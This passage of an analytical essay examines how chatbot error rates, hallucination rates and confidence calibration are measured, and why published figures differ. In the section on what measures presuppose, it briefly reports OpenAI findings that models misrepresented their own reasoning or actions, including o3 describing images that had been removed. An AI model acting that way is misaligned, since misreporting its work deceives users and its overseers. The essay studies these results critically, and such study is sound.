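Test questions may not resemble what people actually ask, so developers also examine conversations with users. For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access look for major and minor errors. The 4.5% figure comes from this audit. OpenAI also reports that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major error. We can't use the two numbers to work out how much the errors cluster, because the second excludes minor errors.

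More recently, OpenAI has used conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether the new model makes any error in these conversations and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that the resulting rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

Comparing models on flagged conversations can also be misleading. If testers choose conversations in which the old model failed, a new model that makes just as many errors overall, but partly different ones, will repeat only some of the flagged errors. It will therefore look better even though it is no more accurate. Flagged conversations also leave out mistakes that users didn't notice, which may be the most harmful ones.

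### Graders and answer keys

People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so most testers use a language model to grade them. This seems to work well for short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the model's grade on only two.

To find responses that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each response ten times and read the ones on which its marks varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The answer key gave 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Another model listed 8,333 UN Volunteers in 2019, and the grader marked it wrong because the key's figure was 8,282. Haas and colleagues decided to accept numbers within a stated range, which for the volunteers was 8,199 to 8,365. This change raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from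 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

Long answers are harder to grade than short ones. When OpenAI had people check claims from its GPT-5 audit, they agreed with the grading model only 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors that the people had missed. That may be true, but if so, the human judgements can't serve as an independent check on the grader.

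Even a good grader can distort a low error rate. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims but also flags 5% of true ones. If 5% of a model's claims are false, the grader will correctly flag 4.5% of all its claims and wrongly flag another 4.75%, for a total of about 9%. If 15% of another model's claims are false, the grader will flag about 18%. The second model's error rate is three times the first's, but it will appear to be only about twice as high.

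The answer key may also be wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. They examined these by hand and found that the grader was mistaken in 15 cases and the person in 13. The other 28 came from problems with the question or the key, which suggests that about 3% of the questions are flawed. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, and two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Some questions asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether to drive or fly.

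Haas and colleagues had to discard many more questions. After they removed near-duplicates (SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and balanced the topics, 1,218 questions were left. They dropped 145 of these, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The figure is probably so high because they had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so favouring questions that models miss tends to keep the flawed ones.

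Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. If 3% of the key's answers are wrong and 12% of a model's answers are marked wrong, up to a quarter of those marked wrong may be correct.

Answers can also go out of date. SimpleQA's writers couldn't ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season might change the answer, but they could ask about season 13. Chatbot users don't restrict themselves to questions with fixed answers. If someone asks who the prime minister is, a model without search may name the person who held the office when its training ended. If that person has since left office, a grader with web access will mark the answer as an error, and the user will have learned something false. An error rate counts this the same way as an invented acronym, although the causes are quite different.

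### Instructions and refusals

Testers can greatly change a model's error rate by changing a sentence in the prompt. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research institute Epoch AI used to ask the benchmark's questions without any such instruction. Under that prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since August 2026, the institute has encouraged guessing by adding "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asking for a single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

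Epoch AI wants to measure how much each model knows, which is hard when a model declines most questions, so the new prompt makes sense for measuring accuracy. But it would be a bad way to measure how often a model misleads people, because it counts guesses the model would not have made if it were free to decline. A model that declines 82% of the questions can get at most 18% of them wrong, however many it would get wrong if it had to guess.

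Safeguards can make a model refuse a question even when it could answer correctly. When Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, and included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Including the substitute answers makes a score more representative of what people get with the product's default settings, but a less accurate measure of Fable 5's own knowledge.

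### What the measures presuppose

Measuring accuracy requires very few assumptions about the model. The grader only has to read the output as ordinary English and compare it with the answer key, so anyone who thinks that outputs have a public meaning can accept the result. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept the number, though they would describe it differently. The same is true of marking individual claims and of comparing a summary with its source.

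The error rate, the hallucination rate and the index also depend on whether a response counts as answering or declining. Haas and colleagues instruct the grader to mark a response wrong if it says that Barack Obama's child may be called James but that the user should check. If the response says that his children are either Malia and Sasha or Malia and Jackie, and that the model isn't sure which, the grader marks the question as not attempted. The grader has to decide whether the response commits to an answer, which seems like deciding whether the model has asserted something.

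But this kind of commitment is much weaker than the one Brandom means. A ticked box on a form differs from a blank one even if a machine fills in the form at random. Butlin and Viebahn can therefore accept these error rates and still deny that chatbots assert anything.

Calling the errors hallucinations also assumes that the model presented them as fact. A wrong answer to Epoch AI's prompt doesn't fit that description, since the prompt asked for a guess. Artificial Analysis goes further and treats every wrong answer in its hallucination rate as a case where the model should have declined to answer or admitted ignorance. This suits a guess like "Portland" for Brenda Johnston's birthplace, but not an answer like "Chicago" for Obama's, if that expresses a false belief, because someone who sincerely believes a falsehood has no ignorance to admit. Both answers count equally towards the rate.

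Measures of deception require the most assumptions. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or what the model has done. It used another model to check the written reasoning behind a large set of typical ChatGPT responses, and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. These figures depend on the assumption that the written reasoning shows what the model took to be true.

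In a different test, OpenAI asked models questions about images it had removed. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. Because the testers knew the images were missing, they could tell, without knowing what the model believed, that a detailed description had no basis. But to show that o3 was deceiving and not just guessing, they would also need evidence that it had detected that the image was missing.

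## How often current models state falsehoods

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested on AA-Omniscience gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on the benchmark's index. In December 2026 the best score was 67, for Claude Fable 5.2. So models have become much better at hard closed-book questions. It is harder to say how often they state falsehoods in everyday use, because researchers have asked different questions and counted different things as errors.

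### Closed-book recall

The scores of 4.8 and 67 come from different versions of the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions it had made public and those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished leading models. It also added new questions and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones. Models scored 2 points lower on the new version on average, with a median difference of 0.6, so the change can't explain the 62-point rise. Newer models' more recent training text probably doesn't explain much of it either, because Jackson and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first became available in 2025.

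Neither version allows any tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version uses 3,000 private questions and runs each one once.

A model can raise its index by knowing more or by guessing less, because

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The table shows both effects. Figures marked "~" are calculated from the published ones, and rounding makes some of them uncertain by a point or more. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus are long superseded and appear only for comparison.

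| Model | Test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025, v1 | 39% | 81% | ~49% | ~−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025, v1 | 36% | ~49% | ~31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026, v1 | 63% | 51% | ~19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sept 2026, v1 | 50% | 15% | ~8% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Oct 2026, v1.1 | ~65% | 50% | ~17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct 2026, v1.1 | 58% | 11% | ~5% | 54 |
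| Claude Fable 5.2 | Dec 2026, v1.1 | 79% | ~57% | ~12% | 67 |

Anthropic's best model, Fable 5.2, gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did because it answers more questions correctly. When it lacks the right answer, it is at least as likely as Claude 4.1 Opus was to give a wrong one rather than decline to answer. Google's models improved mainly by declining more often when they lacked the right answer. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

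Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same index in September, but which one is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 1,000 questions, Argon would get about 500 right and 75 wrong, and Astra about 630 right and 190 wrong. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the two models nearly tie. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Argon would score 500 − 150 = 350 and Astra 630 − 380 = 250.

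Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Argon's hallucination rate fell to 4% after the test changed, while its accuracy fell only from 50% to 48%. Removing flawed questions may have contributed, but GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate only fell from 51% to 50% on the same revised questions. Google may also have altered Argon, which it was still rolling out to selected users at the time. A low hallucination rate can change by a factor of nearly four in a month, so it should always be reported with a date and a version.

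A reported rate should also come with the model's reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon now shares the lowest rate on the test, 4%, with medium reasoning effort, but its rate is 11% with high effort. Perhaps more reasoning makes the model more likely to give an answer it would otherwise have withheld. The next lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions.

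News reports tend to confuse hallucination rates with error rates. The summary of *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes the model as hallucinating "4.2% of the time", but the rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Voss notes that this is the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon therefore failed on at most 55% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 4.2% of those. That is at most about 2.3% of all the questions, so the summary overstates how often the model was wrong.

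All these figures are averages over very different subjects. In the first round of tests, the top models in the six broad fields came from three companies, so the best model overall was not necessarily the best at law or medicine.

### Developers' own tests

Most people ask chatbots easier questions than these. OpenAI repeated its audit of ChatGPT-style conversations for GPT-5.2, and Aigazine reports the results for three models, all now out of date.

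| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. The figures for GPT-5 also differ from those in OpenAI's original audit, which found errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. One rate fell and the other rose, although both audits nominally tested the same model. OpenAI presumably changed the prompts or the grading between them. Comparisons between models are therefore safe within one of these tables, but a difference between figures from the two documents isn't reliable evidence of a trend.

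OpenAI published a hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but it doesn't continue the series, because it uses conversations in which users had flagged an error.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, up from a best score of 55.3% in 2025. Closed-book recall therefore improved on trivia as well as on AA-Omniscience.

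Search raises accuracy more than either improvement, at least on trivia, where tools had already brought scores close to perfect in 2025. Unlike trivia questions, questions about the news or a person's taxes often don't have a short, fixed answer that somebody has already written down.

### News and civic questions

The largest study of how AI assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The study followed an earlier one by the BBC that had found many inaccuracies, and tested whether the assistants had improved and whether the problem extended beyond the BBC. It concluded that assistants "routinely"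 misrepresent the news in every language, territory and platform tested.

"Misrepresent" covers more than stating falsehoods. The journalists judged whether direct quotations were accurate, but EBU also reports on sourcing, missing context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. For example, an assistant might attribute a true statement to the wrong newspaper or add its own slant to a correct account. These are serious faults in a news service, but a combined count of them would overstate how often the assistants got the news itself wrong. The 2025 versions of all four products have also since been superseded.

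Full Fact, Britain's independent fact-checking charity, published a more recent test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in autumn 2026. Fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

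Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented an old figure or policy as current, and several stated a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. This last kind of error can be hard to count, because the statement may be correct for most British readers but wrong for a user in Cardiff. One model once failed to give a coherent answer.

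Asking the same questions every day can catch intermittent errors. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing it on 70 consecutive days is 0.9⁷⁰, or less than 0.1%. Repetition doesn't make up for having only 22 questions, though, because ten weeks of answers about voter ID provide little evidence about other topics.

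Chatbots did worse with rumours. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. This is consistent with the better result on civic questions if the web contains many corrections of old myths but few or none of a week-old fake photograph. Full Fact also chose these claims because they were fooling people, which makes them among the hardest questions of this kind.

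Two other projects suggest that it is hard to give a single error rate for answers to civic questions. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated over 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the British government's website and tested 11 models on factuality, length and how often they abstained. It found that open and closed models, large and small, "can do the job", but that their answers varied widely and had "long tails", so a model with a good average may still give a few people terrible advice about their benefits. MJRC's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, which covers 15 countries, had experts score neutrality, balance and tone alongside factuality, so an average of those scores would show how good an answer is but not whether it is true.

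Some evidence suggests that these errors don't leave people worse informed overall. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people who researched four political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones on all four, even when the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more persuasive. People who used ordinary web search improved as much. The study covered one country, one election and a handful of models in short sessions, and some users may have learned something false even though knowledge improved on average. But it is a useful check on the other studies, because it measured what people believed afterward and they examined only the answers.

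### Money

Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms, tested 18 models on 121 financial questions about subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and needed precise figures.

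But Saturn passed a response only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so a response could fail without containing a false sentence. We can estimate how often this happened from Saturn's breakdown of the failures, if we assume Saturn put each failed response into one category.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
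| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Fabricated a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Gave out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 20.6% |

Over half of the failures were omissions. False statements caused about 5% of all responses to fail if none of the "other reasons" involved one, and about 25% if all of them did. Even the higher estimate is less than half of 57%.

Saturn's standard is a poor measure of how often chatbots say false things, though it is reasonable for professional advice. An answer that explains a tax relief correctly but omits the deadline for claiming it could cost the reader as much as a false one. Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result, since its customers compete with free chatbots for people who want advice. Randall doesn't say whether the chatbots could search the web, which would matter most for out-of-date guidance.

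Some errors start with a false premise in the user's question. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes how the consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An Isa is a British tax-free savings account, and the annual limit was £20,000. ChatGPT gave confident advice without correcting the mistake. Advice on investing £25,000 in an Isa presupposes that this is allowed, much as "The present King of France is bald" presupposes that there is a king. A grader who checks only what the reply states, and not what it presupposes, might find no error, because the wrong number was in the question.

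### Court filings

The best-known examples of chatbot errors come from lawyers who cited cases that don't exist. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The lawyers who signed the filings had asserted that the cases existed, whether or not the chatbot had asserted anything.

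The count rose eightfold while models got much better at recalling facts. Both can happen because the tracker counts cases rather than errors per use. If lawyers used chatbots for ten times as many filings as the year before, an eightfold rise would mean that fabricated citations had become slightly less common per filing. Judges and opposing lawyers have also had more reason to check citations, and the tracker can include only fabrications that someone has noticed. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, including those without errors.

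### Languages other than English

AA-Omniscience and the SimpleQA tests are in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic, a Google dataset covering 12 languages. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. For example, a model might have to answer a question in Hindi about a small Portuguese town that only the Portuguese Wikipedia describes. Mythos Preview answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the models compared.

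This is a demanding test of whether a model can use in one language what it learned in another. It doesn't measure how much more often a model is wrong in Hindi than in English, because the facts are obscure in every language but one. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both languages, about facts that are well documented in each. The EBU found that assistants misrepresented news in all 14 languages, which suggests that the problem affects English speakers too, but the finding doesn't show how much worse it is for speakers of other languages.

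### How 4% and 57% can both be correct

The published figures differ much less when we convert them to the same unit. The last column below gives the estimated share of a model's responses, including those in which it declines to answer, that contain a false answer or a major error.

| Published figure | What it is a share of | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium): 4% | Questions it didn't answer correctly | 2% or less |
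| GPT-5.2 Thinking (superseded): 5.8% | Responses to typical prompts | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5: 50% | Questions it didn't answer correctly | About 17% |
| Saturn's 17 chatbots: 57% | Responses to financial questions | About 5% to 25% |

The remaining differences are real and have several causes. Carbon and Opus 5.5 were scored on the same test under the same rules, so their results differ because of their factual knowledge and their tendency to guess. Carbon gives fewer wrong answers mostly because it declines to answer more often. Although GPT-5.2 is older and weaker than Opus 5.5, it has a lower error rate because OpenAI tested it on typical prompts, while Artificial Analysis tested Opus 5.5 on questions that only an expert would be likely to answer. GPT-5.2 would probably have the higher rate if the two models' questions were swapped.

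Averaging these figures would not give a meaningful error rate for "AI", because the result would depend on the mix of expert and easy questions. A user can learn more from the test that most resembles her own question. If she wants an obscure fact and has turned search off, the AA-Omniscience figures are a fair guide. Saturn's 57% is more relevant to whether she can rely on a chatbot's pension advice alone, though most of the responses it counts may not have contained a false statement.

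## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Error rates usually count a wrong answer the same way whether the chatbot stated it flatly or warned that it might be wrong. Someone who reads "The Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1529" may copy the wrong date into an essay. If the sentence begins "I'm not sure, but I think", she has a reason to check it first. The warning helps her only if it appears mostly on wrong answers, because if the chatbot hedged everything, she couldn't tell which answers to check.

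Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Claims a well-calibrated chatbot makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### Three places to look for confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence is to look at the probabilities it assigns to text. If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:" and the model gives "C" a probability of 0.9, researchers can treat this as 90% confidence in C. This works less well for open questions, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "1494" and "In 1494". It also fails when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", it gives "C" a high probability in the final answer, whatever probability it would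 have given "C" before.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "75% confident". This works with any chatbot, including those whose developers don't reveal the model's probabilities. Or they can look at wording such as "certainly" or "I think", which is what users normally see.

A base model's token probabilities are often fairly well calibrated, but post-training tends to worsen their calibration, partly because of what it rewards. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured this in six models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 6% in the base model to 42% in the chatbot version.

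### Two ways to score it

Suppose three chatbots answer the same five questions, and each gets the first three right and the last two wrong. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Answer | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 (right) | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 (right) | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 (wrong) | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| 5 (wrong) | 60% | 60% | 10% |
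| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.18 | 0 | 0.10 |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Chatbot A's Brier score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.81 + 0.36) / 5 = 0.27. Lower scores are better, and the confident mistake on question 4 accounts for more than half of the total. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

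To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), we group the answers into bins by stated confidence. We then take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Chatbot A gave three answers with 90% confidence and got two right, a gap of 0.233. It gave two with 60% confidence and got one right, a gap of 0.1. Its ECE is (3/5 × 0.233) + (2/5 × 0.1) = 0.18.

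Chatbot B has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) because it states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. A chatbot can therefore be well calibrated without helping users tell which answers to check. Chatbot C has a worse ECE but is far more useful. The ECE can also change when researchers group the answers into different bins.

### ConfidenceBench and its one human

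ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. A quarter of the questions were about things the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, even though all five answered more than half of the questions correctly.

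The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it helps to compare each result with the score chatbot B's strategy would have received. Anyone who is right a fraction a of the time and always states a confidence of a gets a Brier score of a(1 − a). The last column of this table is calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy |
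|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence helped predict which of its answers were right. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more informative than knowing that the model was right about 69% of the time. Flash-Lite would have done better by stating 50% confidence in every answer. That model was one of the newest from Google in the test, so calibration had not improved steadily with each release. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the two leading models, and the replacements may do better.

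The human tester's confidence improved on that fixed label by more than any of these models' did. But the "human baseline" is one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in one session with internet access and a minute for each, and a different volunteer might have ranked first or tenth. ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline, but Claude's lead over the tester is 0.002, and its own score varied by about 0.006 between runs.

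### Confidence for deciding whether to act

A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs to be surer than someone settling a bet. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, designed a score that accounts for this difference. They imagine a user who accepts an answer only if its stated confidence reaches a threshold t. An accepted answer scores 1 if it is right and −t / (1 − t) if it is wrong, and declining scores 0. At a threshold of 90%, one mistake cancels nine right answers, so accepting an answer lowers the expected score unless it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

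Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a simple result. An answer with stated confidence s scores

- s if it is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong

A wrong answer scores about −1.4 at 90% stated confidence and about −3.6 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds 0.09 to the score if the answer is right and subtracts about 2.2 if it is wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them now old. On SimpleQA's trivia questions, the models' ECE ranged from 49.0% to 84.2%. All 12 scored below zero on the new measure, which means that, averaged over the thresholds, a user who relied on their stated confidence would have done better to ignore their answers. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, most of the large models had an ECE below 6%.

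GPT-4o may have stated nearly the same confidence on medical questions (MedQA) as on trivia (SimpleQA), and looked well calibrated on MedQA because it was usually right there. The difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its expected calibration error (ECE). On MedQA, GPT-4o was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 3.5%, so its average confidence was between about 88% and 95%. On SimpleQA, it was right 21.4% of the time with an ECE of 70.5%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on SimpleQA, which seems likely, its average confidence there was about 92%, within the range for MedQA.

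Wu and colleagues reduced the ECE on SimpleQA by correcting the models' stated confidence afterwards. They used a separate set of questions to learn how often answers at each stated confidence were right, and replaced the models' numbers accordingly. For the five models they tried, the ECE fell from between 61% and 89% to 6% or less. But Llama 3.3's score on Wu and colleagues' own measure rose only to 0.024, barely above the 0 that a user gets by rejecting every answer. The corrected Llama did little better than a program that gave the same answers and stated 19%, Llama's average accuracy, every time, which would score about 0.020.

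Changing the question also improved Llama's score without any correction. The score rose from −2.97 to −0.25 when Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the most likely one. Perhaps having to write down alternatives makes it harder for the model to give one answer nearly all the probability.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have found that people are also overconfident on hard questions, though they are often underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect, and research on it goes back to Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff in 1977.

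People can show this effect without being vain. Suppose a student scores 95% on an easy quiz and 30% on a hard one. She has only a rough sense of how each went, so she guesses 80% for the first and 55% for the second. Her guesses move in the right direction but not far enough, which makes her underconfident about the easy quiz and overconfident about the hard one. Ido Erev and others argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgements can produce this pattern.

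Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 language models. Across their question sets, the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and, with one exception, underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The overall 9-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, and an easier mix would have shrunk or even reversed it.

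Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model outputs an estimated age at death and the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the actual figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

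Models varied widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence grew almost point for point as the questions got harder. This effect was nearly absent in DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Reasoning models may be better at estimating a probability when they can work one out, as they can here from what they know about life expectancy, but that is quite different from judging whether they have remembered a treaty's date correctly.

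In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three older models with people who had taken quizzes for Don Moore and Paul Healy's 2008 research. The models' confidence varied even less with the difficulty of the questions than the people's did. The comparison is loose because Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain the original quiz questions, so the models answered different ones.

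The models also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. If a model's stated confidence changes with its role in this way, it can't be a simple measure of the model's knowledge.

Xu and colleagues got better-calibrated confidence estimates by showing a model ten questions, asking how many it could answer correctly, and collecting its answers in a separate prompt. On expert-level chemistry, this reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 48.5% to 16.1%. But a user who sees an estimate of four out of ten still doesn't know which four answers to believe.

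### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer appears. They gave models a multiple-choice question with one option filled in as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared in the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

All six open-weight models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, which they tested separately, showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

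Only one of the four options could be correct, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. It was lower, but still above 100%, when they appeared as the user's answers.

This is surprising, because chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect infers that it must have been confident in any answer it gave. That inference would be mistaken in these experiments, because the researchers presented each option in turn as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones. The model seems to rely on the record of the conversation, much as someone might read an old diary entry in her own handwriting and assume she had good reasons for what she wrote.

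Presenting a chatbot's answer as the user's suggestion generally lowered the chatbot's confidence and improved its calibration. Anyone can try this by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right.

### What listeners do with confident wording

Most users never ask a model to state its confidence as a number. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to express certainty or uncertainty in words with each answer, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When GPT-4o used an expression that people rated as strong, such as "I'm 100% sure", it was wrong 15% of the time on average, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model was wrong 49% of the time when it used strong expressions.

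GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and the Llama models were about equally accurate however they worded their answers. A rate of 15% might be tolerable if hedged answers were wrong much more often, because users could then tell which answers were more reliable. The wording depended more on the customs of each language than on whether the answer was correct. In Japanese, whose speakers often hedge, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong.

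To see how people respond, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. The participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They had little besides this wording to go on when they chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

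Participants relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, and 79% of the time in Japanese. The same people also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Discounting hedges makes sense if they are ordinary politeness, but it means that a developer can't make Japanese users more careful just by having the chatbot hedge more often.

Multiplying how often people rely on strong wording by how often GPT-4o is wrong when it uses such wording gives 7.5% for English (0.66 × 0.11) and 11.7% for Japanese. This estimates how often a strongly worded answer would be both false and believed. The two rates come from different sets of questions, so the estimate is better for comparing languages than for predicting what happens in real conversations.

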